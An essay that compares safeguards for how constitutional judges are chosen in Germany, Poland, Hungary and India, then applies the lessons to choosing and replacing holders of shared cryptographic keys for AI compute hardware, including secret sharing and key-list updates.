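The first rule prevents a government from adding a third panel, filling it with allies and sending it all the important cases. The journalist Maximilian Steinbeis described this scenario in 2019. But the amendment did not protect the two-thirds vote requirement, which forces the parties to agree on judges, so a simple majority can still abolish it.

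A government that abolished it would control only the Bundestag's half of the seats, and only as they fell vacant. But half may be enough, because in important types of case a panel needs five of its eight judges to find a breach of the constitution, so four can block that finding. In his evidence to the Bundestag, *Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (20/12977) und des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes*, Steinbeis adds that a government could make the court more cautious merely by threatening abolition.

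Böckenförde reports that Michael Eichberger, a former judge of the court, explained the main reason for leaving the two-thirds vote out of the Basic Law. If it were included, a party with just over a third of the seats could block every election, and the majority could not get around the block by changing the rule. Eichberger thought this worry made sense only if there was no other way to end a deadlock, and the same reform created another way.

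Under the new fallback rule, if a chamber has not elected a successor two months after a seat falls due, the court proposes candidates, whom the chamber is free to ignore. The court does not need to wait for a request, so a chamber cannot delay the process by not making one. Three months after the proposal, the other chamber may also elect the judge, still by a two-thirds majority, and whichever chamber elects one first fills the seat. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes und des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes* (2024) estimates that the first chamber has about six months in all. The right to fill the seat returns to the original chamber at the next vacancy.

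This fallback would fail if one party could block both chambers. In *Sachverständigen-Stellungnahme*, written for the German Bar Association, Karpenstein (2024) thinks this unlikely because the states hold elections at different times and mostly have coalition governments. He also considers the opposite danger, that a majority in one chamber will refuse to bargain with a reasonable minority and wait for the other chamber to choose. But the majority would still need two thirds in the other chamber, so it could not wait for a friendlier selector with a lower threshold, as PiS could in Poland.

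The fallback is less than two years old, and the first serious dispute was resolved without using it. In the summer of 2025, the Bundestag failed to elect the Social Democrats' candidate, Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, after a media campaign against her. She withdrew in August, according to DW. Reuters' *German parliament appoints three new judges to Constitutional Court* (2025) reported that the Bundestag elected three judges itself in September.

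It may now be too late to fill the gap. One of the four parties behind the amendment lost all its seats in the February 2025 election, and the other three have 413 of 630, seven short of two thirds. They would need help from the Left party or the AfD to protect the two-thirds vote, but the governing coalition could abolish it alone. In February 2026 the Bundestag (2026) rejected a petition for stronger protection and called the existing law appropriate.

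A sentence in Poland's constitution stating that judges elect the fifteen judges on the council would probably have stopped the 2017 law. PiS could not amend the constitution, so the law could have stood only if the Constitutional Tribunal had misread plain words. The same protection would not have stopped the change in Hungary, where the nominating committee was already in the constitution and the government had the votes to amend it.

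### Judges who can strike down amendments

India's Supreme Court can strike down even a constitutional amendment. In 1973 it held that parliament may not use amendments to destroy the constitution's "basic structure", a set of principles that the court itself identifies.

The court used this power in October 2015 to protect the way judges were chosen. India's constitution has the president appoint senior judges after consulting the Chief Justice and other judges. In 1993 the court interpreted "consultation" to mean something close to consent, and from then on a group of its own senior judges, called the collegium, effectively chose new judges. In August 2014 parliament voted, with nobody voting against, to replace the collegium with a National Judicial Appointments Commission. By the end of that year, sixteen of the 29 state legislatures had ratified the amendment, one more than required.

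The commission had six members: the Chief Justice, the next two most senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". The prime minister, the Chief Justice and the leader of the opposition were to choose the eminent persons together. Any two members could block a candidate, so a candidate needed at least five of the six votes.

Four of the five judges who heard the case struck down the amendment. They reasoned that judicial independence is part of the basic structure and requires judges to have the decisive say in appointments. The three judges on the commission could block a candidate but not choose one, and two members with no legal experience could defeat a candidate whom all three judges supported. The majority also objected to the law minister's seat, since the government is a party to more cases than anyone else.

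Justice Jasti Chelameswar dissented. He argued that the constitution's basic structure rules out giving the government unlimited power to choose judges, but does not require judges to choose them. The commission gave the government one vote in six. He also criticised the collegium's secrecy, saying that even other judges of the court could not see its records. Kurian Joseph, who voted with the majority, agreed that the collegium lacked transparency.

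The obvious objection to the ruling is that the judges were protecting their own power. Every judge on the court stood to gain or lose from the result, so they could not avoid the conflict of interest, but they could have been more cautious because of it. The government could not have chosen anyone alone under the commission, which had wider political support than any of the Hungarian or Polish changes. The dissent therefore seems more convincing on the commission as parliament designed it.

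The commission's voting rules gave the majority a better argument. The amendment fixed the commission's six members, but the rule that any two of them could block a candidate was only in an ordinary Act. A later government could have used a simple majority in parliament to lower the votes needed for approval from five to four. The law minister would then have needed the support of only the two eminent persons and one judge. The court could have prevented this by requiring the threshold to be in the constitution, without restoring the collegium.

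A court that could strike down constitutional amendments, as India's can, might have stopped the Hungarian amendment of July 2010, because none of the judges had yet been chosen under the new procedure. But Hungary's Constitutional Court had held that it could not review amendments. Its reasoning, which Arato calls fallacious, was that an amendment becomes part of the constitution and so cannot violate it. In 2013, when the government's appointees were about to become a majority of the court, parliament added a narrow form of review to the constitution. Under the text published by the Hungarian government, the president can refer an amendment to the court only for faults in procedure, and must sign it if the court finds none.

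In Poland, PiS needed only an ordinary law in 2017, not a constitutional amendment. The Constitutional Tribunal could review that law, but it upheld the law after the Tribunal's membership had changed. Judicial review can protect the rule about who chooses only while the judges are independent, so a government that plans carefully will take control of the reviewing court first.

### Waiting for an election

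Some constitutions require an election before a majority can complete an amendment. Norway's parliament can adopt an amendment only if it was proposed before the last election and wins two thirds of the votes. The members who vote on it may therefore belong to a different majority from those who proposed it.

Under such a rule, Fidesz could have proposed its new nominating committee in 2010 but not adopted it until after the election of April 2014. Until then it would have needed an opposition group's support to nominate each constitutional judge. It won 133 of the 199 seats in 2014, exactly the two thirds it needed, and lost that majority in a by-election the following February. The rule would have slowed the change by four years and then left less than a year to adopt it. (This assumes the same election result, although Fidesz had rewritten the electoral law in the meantime.)

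A delay that covered only constitutional amendments would not have applied to Poland's 2017 law. If it had also covered laws on the judicial council, PiS would have had to wait until after the October 2019 election, which it won. So the delay would have kept judges choosing who filled the seats for about two more years.

A weaker version requires only one vote but delays the change until after an election. Under the US constitution's 27th Amendment, a change to the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election to the House of Representatives. Israel's 2025 law on judicial selection was also set to take effect only after an election, but that delay was part of the law itself, so the majority that passed the law could have shortened the delay. The American delay is safer because Congress cannot remove it on its own.

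Delaying when a rule change takes effect does little against a government that expects to win again, but it would have stopped Fidesz and PiS from immediately filling seats under their new rules.

Requiring a delay also slows repairs. If Hungary had Norway's rule, Tisza's 2026 amendments would have to wait until after the election due in 2030. Under the same rule, Germany's amendment could not have passed before the February 2025 election, and afterwards its supporters would have been seven votes short.

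### Consent from a second body

As a further safeguard, the German state justice ministers' draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes* (Niedersächsisches Justizministerium), would have required the Bundesrat's consent to any change in the law on the Constitutional Court. At present the Bundesrat can object to such a change, but the Bundestag can overrule the objection.

Karpenstein makes the fullest case for requiring the Bundesrat's consent. The court settles disputes between the federal government and the states, and each side elects half of its judges. Yet a simple majority in the Bundestag can change the court's rules, including those for how the Bundesrat elects its half. Requiring consent would also be more flexible than putting every detail in the Basic Law, since the two chambers could still update the rules by ordinary majorities. If requiring consent for all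 the rules goes too far, he suggests requiring it only for those on electing judges and on how many judges must agree to a ruling.

The four parties rejected this. According to Böckenförde, they refused because federal politicians did not want the states to gain power, even if that left the court less protected. That is a poor reason, although it is fair to worry that states might demand unrelated favours in return for their consent.

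Requiring a second body's consent only helps if that body is independent of the first and likely to stay so. In Poland, the Senate and the president could both have resisted the 2017 law. But PiS controlled the Senate, which could not have blocked the law anyway. President Duda vetoed the first version but then compromised, so the change was delayed by only about five months.

Hungary had no second chamber. President Sólyom could return the June 2010 bill to parliament but not block it. Even an absolute veto would have lasted only until August, when his term ended and Pál Schmitt, a Fidesz politician whom parliament had already elected, took over.

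Requiring judges' consent would probably have stopped the Polish law, but it would also let a closed group of judges veto its own reform. Voters could be the second body instead. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026) reports that Hungary's new government plans to hold a referendum on its new constitution. But Turkish voters approved both changes to their judicial council, each time as part of a larger package. A separate question on who chooses the judges would better show what voters want.

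### The case against strong entrenchment

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, and it protects bad rules as well as good ones. Hungary's old nominating committee had left two seats on the Constitutional Court empty for two years. If changing the committee had required the opposition's agreement, the parties might have left more seats empty and had no way to end the deadlock. India's ruling preserved a selection method that even one judge in the majority considered badly flawed.

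A government can also entrench a selector it has already captured. In 2010 Fidesz's majority raised the threshold for electing Hungary's chief prosecutor from a simple majority to two thirds and lengthened the term from six years to nine. Kovács and Tóth point out that if parliament could not reach two thirds when the term ended in 2019, the existing prosecutor would stay. So a change that looked like a safeguard for the prosecutor's independence still allowed Fidesz to elect its own candidate with the two thirds it had, and prevented a later government with a smaller majority from replacing him.

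Fidesz did the same with legislation. It expanded the list of subjects that only a two-thirds majority can regulate to more than thirty, including pensions and some taxes, according to Verfassungsblog. For years its opponents debated what to do if they won only a simple majority, and some wanted to replace the constitution anyway. Verfassungsblog's *Why Throw a Constitution out of the Window* (2021) argued that if Fidesz's changes were illegitimate even with a two-thirds majority, nobody could accept the same thing from a smaller one. This is consistent, but it would have left a new government with captured institutions it had no lawful way to change. Tisza avoided this problem only because it won two thirds itself.

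Limits on judicial review also helped Tisza. I-CONnect's *Hungary's Constitutional Boomerang* observes that Orbán's majority restricted the court to reviewing whether amendments followed the correct procedure, which now leaves his successor equally free to amend the constitution. If Hungary's court had held the same powers as India's in 2026, judges chosen by Fidesz could have struck down the amendment that ended some of their own terms.

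This is a reason to look at who is entrenching a rule and what else they entrench with it, not to leave the rules to a simple majority, which would have made the Hungarian change easier. Four parties had to agree on Germany's amendment, and none of them could expect to control the court through it. In Hungary one alliance entrenched its own choices, helped by an electoral system that can turn little more than half the votes into two thirds of the seats. Verfassungsblog (2026) warns that as long as one party can win that many seats, it can also abolish any new limit that Tisza adopts. A more proportional electoral system might therefore protect Hungary's selectors better than a higher threshold would.

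A threshold should also come with a fair fallback rule, and both need the same protection. Germany's state ministers proposed putting both in the Basic Law, as did Sauer's *Stellungnahme*, another submission to the Bundestag. If the constitution protects only the threshold, a minority can block appointments indefinitely, while protecting only the fallback lets a majority abolish the threshold so that the fallback never applies.

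Parties that want such protection have to act while they still have enough votes to pass it. Steinbeis and his colleagues proposed safeguards for the constitutional court of Thuringia, a German state, in April 2024, but the state parliament did not adopt them. That September the AfD won more than a third of the parliament's seats, enough to block any change to the state constitution.

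## Who would hold AI compute keys, and who would choose them?

A government that changes how a court's members are chosen usually knows who will benefit. Shared control of AI hardware is still a proposal, so its designers could decide who picks the keyholders before anyone has a key they want to keep. So far, they have given much more thought to how the signatures would work than to who would sign.

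### What the hardware would check

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. All data and instructions for the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could block any job that broke the rules stored on it. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would wipe its secret keys and could destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

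The processor would use digital signatures to check whether the right people had approved something. Each keyholder has a secret private key, and the processor stores the matching public key. *Governable AI* (2025) describes the steps for a similar device. A computer condenses the file that needs approval into a short code called a hash, and a chip in the keyholder's USB stick signs the hash with the private key. The device that receives the file recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the file after it was signed, so the file can travel over an insecure connection.

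Under k-of-n control, the hardware acts only when at least *k* of the *n* keyholders have signed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the paper by Petrie and colleagues, includes a short program that checks this. The program takes a list of valid keys and the number *k*. It counts only signatures from keys on the list, counts each keyholder once, and accepts the signed file when the count reaches *k*.

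If six of nine keyholders must sign, any four can stop the job, as on a committee. But the hardware counts only signatures, so a keyholder who is ill or boycotting has the same effect as one who refuses. Under such a rule, the PiS boycott that helped Poland's council list pass in May 2026 would have counted as votes against the list.

Vacancies matter for the same reason. If three of the nine keyholders have died or resigned, all six who remain must sign. Anyone who can delay the choice of successors can therefore make the hardware harder to use, or impossible to use after a fourth vacancy.

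Depending on the design, a signature could approve a single training run or renew an operating licence that lets a chip run for a few months. Petrie and colleagues argue that letting a licence expire is the only reliable way to shut down a chip remotely, because its owner can block an incoming order to stop. Signatures could also approve new rules for the chips or unlock a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model.

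### Why share control?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of AI compute keys that later proposals build on, in which chips start a large job only after every party has signed it. It compares this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open. The aim is to stop any single company, official or state from taking a step that could harm everyone else.

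Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likens this to distributing a veto, and adds that it would make smuggled chips useless to their recipients. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that several democracies jointly build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding states would share control so that the United States could not seize the data centres once the AI was ready.

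Other plans leave control within one state. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports on a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to throttle or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a hypothetical project run by the US government in which Congress lets a board of technical experts block the training of new models. Such a board could restrain the project's managers, but a foreign government would have to trust that American politics would keep the board independent.

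Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that sharing control makes it harder for one party to act alone but gives enormous power to everyone with a veto. A keyholder could block a useful medical model to win a concession on trade. Keyholders would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and the developer may want to keep those details secret. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think perhaps only extreme risks would justify it.

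### Who would hold the keys?

| Proposal | What the keys would control | Who would hold them | Who picks the holder | Who picks the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Large training runs | Regulators, auditors or an international body | Left open | Left open |
| Belfield | Frontier training runs | Parties to an agreement on advanced chips, presumably states | Presumably each state | Left open |
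| Petrie and colleagues | Operating licences | A set of governments | Each country's political system | The same, unless somebody changes the list of governments |
| Forethought | Data centre kill switches and access to model weights | Nine founding states | Each country's political system | The same, unless the members amend the treaty |

A government usually appoints the head of a regulator, member states choose the leaders of an international body, and a company may choose and pay its own auditor. If any of these bodies held a key, whoever already makes that choice would also be choosing a keyholder. If Hungary's media regulator had held a key in 2010, the governing parties would have gained control of the key when they created the new Media Council.

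Belfield discusses shared keys as part of a treaty on advanced chips. Elsewhere in the paper, he considers an AI project led by the United States with its allies. He expects the US government to make that project's decisions, and to notify or consult its allies without giving them a formal say. Sharing keys differs from consulting allies in the same way that consent differs from advice in Sri Lanka. An ally whose key was required could block a training run, while an ally with only a right to be consulted could complain or leave.

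*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), another companion to the paper by Petrie and colleagues, has the fullest discussion of keyholders. Its basic design gives keys to a small set of major states or groups of states. The manufacturer would load their public keys into each device during assembly, and all of these "approvers" would have to sign any change to the rules. Smaller states could share a key as a bloc, which would need its own way of choosing who signs.

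The paper also considers k-of-n voting but predicts that major states would resist it. If a state lacked the votes to block a rule, the others could agree on one that slowed only the chips that state used. But a state that doubts it will stay powerful might prefer k-of-n voting, because it could one day need to join others against a dominant state.

Requiring every signature makes deadlock likely, and the chips stop when a set of rules expires, after a period such as three months. The design therefore lets a smaller number of approvers extend the old rules. If one signature is enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them in a hidden data centre. If an extension takes two signatures out of three, any two states can threaten to shut down the third state's chips. This fallback therefore shifts bargaining power, as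 it did with Spain's judicial council, but here a failure to agree could stop every chip.

Whoever can sign rule changes can also choose the next keyholders. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an update could change which parties may approve later updates, or how many of them must agree. If such an update needed only five of nine signatures, five keyholders could remove the other four without waiting for their terms to end. A unanimity rule would prevent this, but it would also let a captured keyholder veto its own removal.

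### Nine founders and one large shareholder

The keyholders in Forethought's proposal would be the project's nine founding states: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Their leaders would all have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part. Unlocking the weights would take two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

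If the kill switches rely on an order to stop, a government that has seized a data centre could cut the connection before the order arrives. Expiring licences would avoid this problem, for the reason Petrie and colleagues give, as long as the government could not also break into the hardware.

Dividing the weights gives better protection before a model is in use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a stricter version called model splitting, in which each party holds a different part of the model and nobody can run it without the others. But once six founders have unlocked a complete copy, a state that keeps the copy no longer needs their permission.

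The voting rules of Forethought's project determine how safe the founders' keys are, because those rules also cover amendments to the treaty. Votes are based on investment. The United States would have 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders.

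The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the second condition and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty. Companies may buy equity, but they get no votes. If only voting equity counts towards the total, and companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on offer, the voters would hold 78 points, and the 52 held by the United States would be exactly two thirds. The United States could then rewrite the treaty, including the rules on keys, without any ally's support.

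This is probably an oversight, since Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong. It still matters, because a small gap in the text was enough to change how judges were chosen in Poland. To fix it, the treaty itself should include the founders' condition and state whether non-voting equity counts towards the total.

### When the key belongs to a government

A chip can check that a signature matches a country's key, but not who governs the country or how they came to power. If Hungary had held a key since 2009, the key would have passed to Viktor Orbán's government in 2010 and to Péter Magyar's in 2026, without any theft or change to the list of valid keys. A successful coup would transfer the key in the same way.

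Most changes of government are legitimate, and voters should be able to change their country's policy on AI. But shared keys are meant to guard against governments as well as companies. A leader who has captured the courts and the electoral commission would also hold the country's key, and fewer people would be able to object to how the leader used it.

Spreading the keys among several countries helps a great deal if their politics are independent. Suppose each of Forethought's nine founding countries has a 10 percent chance of falling under a leader who would misuse its key. The chance that six do, enough to unlock the weights, is less than one in ten thousand. The chance that four do, enough to block the others, is just under 1 percent. But the chance that at least one does is 61 percent, and its leader could use the kill switch if one founder is enough to trigger it.

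The countries would not be fully independent, though. Belfield points out that America's East Asian allies rely on it for defence against China, so Washington might obtain their signatures without changing who governs them. The number of keys would then overstate the number of separate decisions, even though nobody had taken control of those who choose the keyholders.

A state could divide its votes among several officials, such as a minister, a judge and an opposition leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises a similar possibility but warns that states would have an incentive to make their representatives vote as a bloc. Having a different domestic body choose each official would make bloc voting harder. It would also bring back the problems of choosing judges and regulators, because a government could get the officials' votes by changing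 who appoints them.

### How close is any of this?

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo calling for research on such chips, set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. A blog post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, reports that an early prototype was successfully demonstrated in November 2024, but that no projects of this kind were still active when the post was written.

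Shared control is less developed than the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of governing AI through hardware and put multiparty control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative". It had no prototype as of April 2026. Ansari lists several major open questions, including how to choose the signatories, how to manage the keys, and what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

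More recent discussion has not settled who should be in charge of an AI kill switch. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (October 2026), Frazier still found it unclear who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. In *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji described how a switch might work at each level of an AI system, from the chips upwards. In September, the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

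The delay before chips with governance features are in wide use could make it easier to agree on a fair selection rule. Ansari cites an estimate that building these features into chips would take between 18 months and four years, and that spreading the chips widely would take another four years. Most of the governments that negotiated the rules would face an election before then, so, as with Israel's 2025 law, they could not be sure that they would be the ones to benefit.

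### How existing bodies choose successors

Keys could also go to people who do not represent governments. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, already has such an arrangement for the root key, a cryptographic key that lets computers check that answers from the internet's address system are genuine. Three AI and social media companies have also set up bodies that are meant to be partly independent of their managers or investors.

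| Body | Who chose the first members | Who chooses the next ones | Who can amend the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN's root-key volunteers, since 2010 | ICANN | ICANN | ICANN |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as announced in 2023 | Anthropic | The trustees | Usually the trustees together with the board or shareholders, but a large enough majority of shareholders can act alone |
| The OpenAI Foundation's board, as of October 2025 | The board of OpenAI's existing non-profit | The board | The board, within commitments made to two state attorneys general |
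| Meta's Oversight Board, under its 2019 charter | Meta, then Meta together with the first co-chairs | A committee of the board, with formal appointment by trustees | Meta, a majority of the board and a majority of the trustees together |

ICANN's volunteers are the closest match to AI keyholders, because they hold credentials that staff need to use a real key. Seven volunteers serve each of two secure sites in the United States, and normally at least three of the seven must take part before staff can use the root key there. Another seven hold what ICANN would need to restore a backup, and five of them would have to take part.

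The volunteers cannot be ICANN employees, but ICANN picks them from the people who apply and keeps the equipment in its own buildings. When the pandemic stopped most travel in April 2020, several volunteers mailed their physical keys to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony by video. This was a sensible response to an emergency, and anyone could watch online. Still, a k-of-n rule does little to restrain an organisation that chooses the keyholders, houses the equipment and can collect the keys.

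The other three bodies rely at least partly on co-option, in which existing members choose new ones. Anthropic's trust can elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so after the first round neither managers nor investors choose them. But if enough investors agree, they can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, though Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not give the percentage required. This override is useful if the trustees behave badly, but the trust is partly meant to restrain the investors who hold it.

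A board can lose control of its own succession without any change to the rules, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023, four of the non-profit's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within a week, Altman was returning and three of the four directors were leaving. The board still formally chose its new members, but the employees and Microsoft had made it very hard to choose people who would not take Altman back.

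Since October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the company that runs OpenAI's business. At first, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were choosing themselves. The Foundation therefore had little independence from the company it was supposed to oversee.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, has the best protection against amendment of the three. Meta cannot change the charter unless both the board and the trustees agree. But Meta appointed the trustees and funds the board. An AI keyholder whose salary and office depended on a developer would have the same weakness, however carefully the charter set out how to choose a successor.

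## How should a replacement AI keyholder be chosen?

A charter can name a successor, but AI chips will reject that person's signatures until somebody completes a technical step. In one design, the keyholders each have a share of a single private key, and some of them create new shares for a new group. In another, every holder has a separate key, and somebody updates the list of valid keys that the hardware checks. The design affects who can appoint a keyholder in practice.

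### Shares of a single key

Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, divides a key so that a fixed number of holders can use it together. In Shamir's version, the key is the height at which a curve crosses a graph's vertical axis, and each share is another point on the curve. If two holders must act together, the curve is a straight line, because it takes two points to determine a line.

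Suppose the key is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The holders at positions 1, 2 and 3 have the shares 10, 13 and 16, and any two of them can draw the line and find the 7. Real systems use huge numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. If five holders must act, the line is replaced by a curve that takes five points to determine. The holders can also sign without assembling the key, because each can produce part of the signature.

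If the shares never change, a thief has the whole life of the key to collect enough of them. Schultz (2007), in *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing*, credits Ostrovsky and Yung with the first solution, in 1991, but considers it too inefficient to use. *Proactive Secret Sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, described an efficient one in 1995. The holders add a random curve whose height is zero at the axis, which changes every share but not the key.

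Adding 2*x* to the example changes the shares to 12, 17 and 22, but the key is still 7. A thief with the first holder's old share and the second holder's new one would draw a line through 10 and 17 and get 3 instead of 7. Herzberg and colleagues point out that for a key that lasts five years, renewing the shares weekly cuts the time a thief has to steal enough of them from five years to one week.

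Renewal keeps the same holders. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, showed how to change them, a process now called resharing. A group of old holders large enough to use the key takes part, and each member splits their own share among the new holders. Each new holder then combines the pieces they receive into a new share.

In the example, the holders of 10 and 13 could find the key, 7, by doubling 10 and subtracting 13. They could instead split their shares along the lines 10 + 3*x* and 13 + 2*x*. The first new holder receives the values at *x* = 1, which are 13 and 15, then doubles the first, subtracts the second and gets 11. The second new holder does the same with the values at *x* = 2, which are 16 and 17, and gets 15. The line through 11 at *x* = 1 and 15 at *x* = 2 crosses the vertical axis at 7, so the new group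 has the same key, although nobody has put it together.

Schultz notes that a dishonest old holder could ruin the new shares under this early method. Later designs make the old holders prove they split their real shares. One of these designs, *Pivot* (2026), keeps the same public key when the group changes. An AI chip could likewise keep one public key for life.

Any group of holders large enough to use the key can also give it to others. If five of nine holders can sign, the same five can create new shares for nine allies and leave out the other four holders. A charter might require seven votes to admit a new holder, but the mathematics would not enforce that rule.

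### A list of separate keys

Under The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software securely, a device accepts a new list of top-level keys only if enough keyholders from the old list and enough from the new one have signed it. The new list's version number must be exactly one higher than the old one's, so that nobody can bring back an earlier list. A device that has missed several updates must check each one in order.

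Schultz objects that this chain of lists keeps growing and that each update may need many signatures. This matters for a large computer network whose members change constantly, but nine keyholders with two replacements a year would need only about twenty lists in a decade.

For AI keys, a list seems better than a shared key, because the hardware can require five signatures for a training run and seven for a change to the list. The list also records who held a key and when, whereas a shared key's signature looks the same whoever made it. This is an inference from how the two designs work, since the papers on secret sharing were not about AI.

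### Why a retired holder's share must stop working

Suppose each departing keyholder gives her share to her successor and secretly keeps a copy. If two of the original nine leave each year and the shares never change, by the third year five former holders could sign without any current holder.

Simply passing on shares can fail even sooner. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) gives an example in which five computers share a key that is safe as long as an attacker has no more than two shares. An attacker who controls two computers in the old group and two in the new one can collect three different shares, which are enough to recover the key.

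Resharing stops people from combining old shares with new ones, but the old shares still work with each other. Desmedt and Jajodia's result implies that at least *n − k + 1* holders must erase their old shares. If any five of nine holders can act, five must erase theirs, leaving at most four old shares. Holders can't prove that they erased shares they could have copied, so this protection depends on at least five of them being honest.

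The handover itself is also risky, since an attacker may have people in both the old and new groups. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) temporarily doubles the number of shares an attacker can have without learning the key. In a group of nine, that would raise the limit from four to eight.

If the chip uses a list of separate keys, a retired holder's copy of a key stops working once the chip has received the new list. But whoever controls a data centre could block the update and keep using the signatures of five former holders. The Update Framework limits this attack by giving each list an expiry date. To enforce that date, an AI chip would also need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

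### The real selector

Whoever can direct the key shares to new holders chooses the keyholders in practice, whatever the charter says. In Schultz's thesis, a system administrator identifies the new computers and directs the shares to them. This is sensible if one organisation owns all the computers, but with AI keys it would let the administrator's employer choose the keyholders.

The League of Entropy, a group of organisations that jointly publish random numbers, is closer to what AI keys would need. According to drand's *QRL joins League of Entropy* (2021), the League evaluated and voted on new members every quarter. But drand's *Concepts*, which specifies the software the League runs, has a coordinator collect the participants' public keys, write the list of members and send it to the others. If the coordinator listed a different organisation from the one the League voted for and nobody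 noticed, the coordinator would have chosen the new member.

Whoever controls the update can also use it as a veto. If a panel chose an AI keyholder and the chip manufacturer refused to sign the new list, the seat would stay empty. South Korea's acting president similarly left seats on the Constitutional Court empty in 2024.

The best solution is probably to give the panel its own keys, so that chips accept a new keyholder only when enough panel members have signed. The chips would then need a list of the panel's members, and whoever could change that list would control the panel. This too is an inference, as is the further precaution that each new holder should have to sign something with the new key before the old key stops working.

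### An illustrative example

Suppose five of nine keyholders must sign before a large training run can start. A seven-member panel fills vacancies, and each appointment needs five votes. One government names two of the panel's members. It can't appoint a keyholder alone, and it can't block an appointment either, because blocking takes three votes (7 − 5 + 1).

The panel exists under that country's law, and the country's parliament now rewrites the law so that the government names five of the panel's seven members. The government can then fill every vacancy alone. The table covers a case in which two of the original holders leave each year and their successors are loyal to the government.

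| Time since the new law | Loyal holders | Other holders | Can the loyal holders sign alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 9 | No |
| End of the first year | 2 | 7 | No |
| End of the second year | 4 | 5 | No, but they need only one more signature |
| First vacancy in the third year | 5 | 4 | Yes |

With five keys, the government can also stop every training run, because the other four holders are too few to approve one. It has not dismissed any keyholders or changed the number of signatures needed.

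Longer terms would slow this down, as they do on courts. With one vacancy a year, the government would get its fifth key only in the fifth year. If terms stayed the same, raising the number of required signatures from five to seven would prevent the government from signing alone until the fourth year, but would let it block every training run in the second, as soon as it had three keys.

### Requiring the holders' consent

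Now suppose the chips accept no change to the panel or the valid-key list unless seven of the nine current holders sign it. The parliament can still pass its law, but the chips will keep recognising the old panel. The government would have to persuade or coerce seven holders, none of whom owes it anything. The rule also helps if the government captures the panel another way, such as by bribing three more members, because any three holders can block the panel's candidates.

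The drawback is that three absent or hostile holders can stop all change, including ordinary replacements, because every replacement changes the valid-key list. With two seats vacant, all seven remaining holders must sign. After a third vacancy only six remain, and nobody can ever change the list again. Training runs could continue until the fifth vacancy and would then stop for good.

Even experts lose keys. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not count the votes in its own election because Moti Yung, one of three trustees who each held a share of the decryption key, had lost his share (Schneier on Security, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). Yung had co-written the 1995 paper on renewing shares.

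The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude, according to its statement in *When your security is too secure*. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results* reports that it cancelled the result and switched to a system that needs only two of the three. The new system still works if one part is lost, but it lets two trustees collude. The association could hold another election, but AI keyholders who lost too many keys might have no way to start again.

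The seven-signature rule can also protect a panel that the government already controls. Suppose the government gets its five panel seats before the rule takes effect. During the first year, the seven other holders can still restore the old panel if they all agree. Once the government has a third loyal holder, early in the second year, those three can block any attempt to restore it. Fidesz's two-thirds rule for electing Hungary's chief prosecutor had the same defect.

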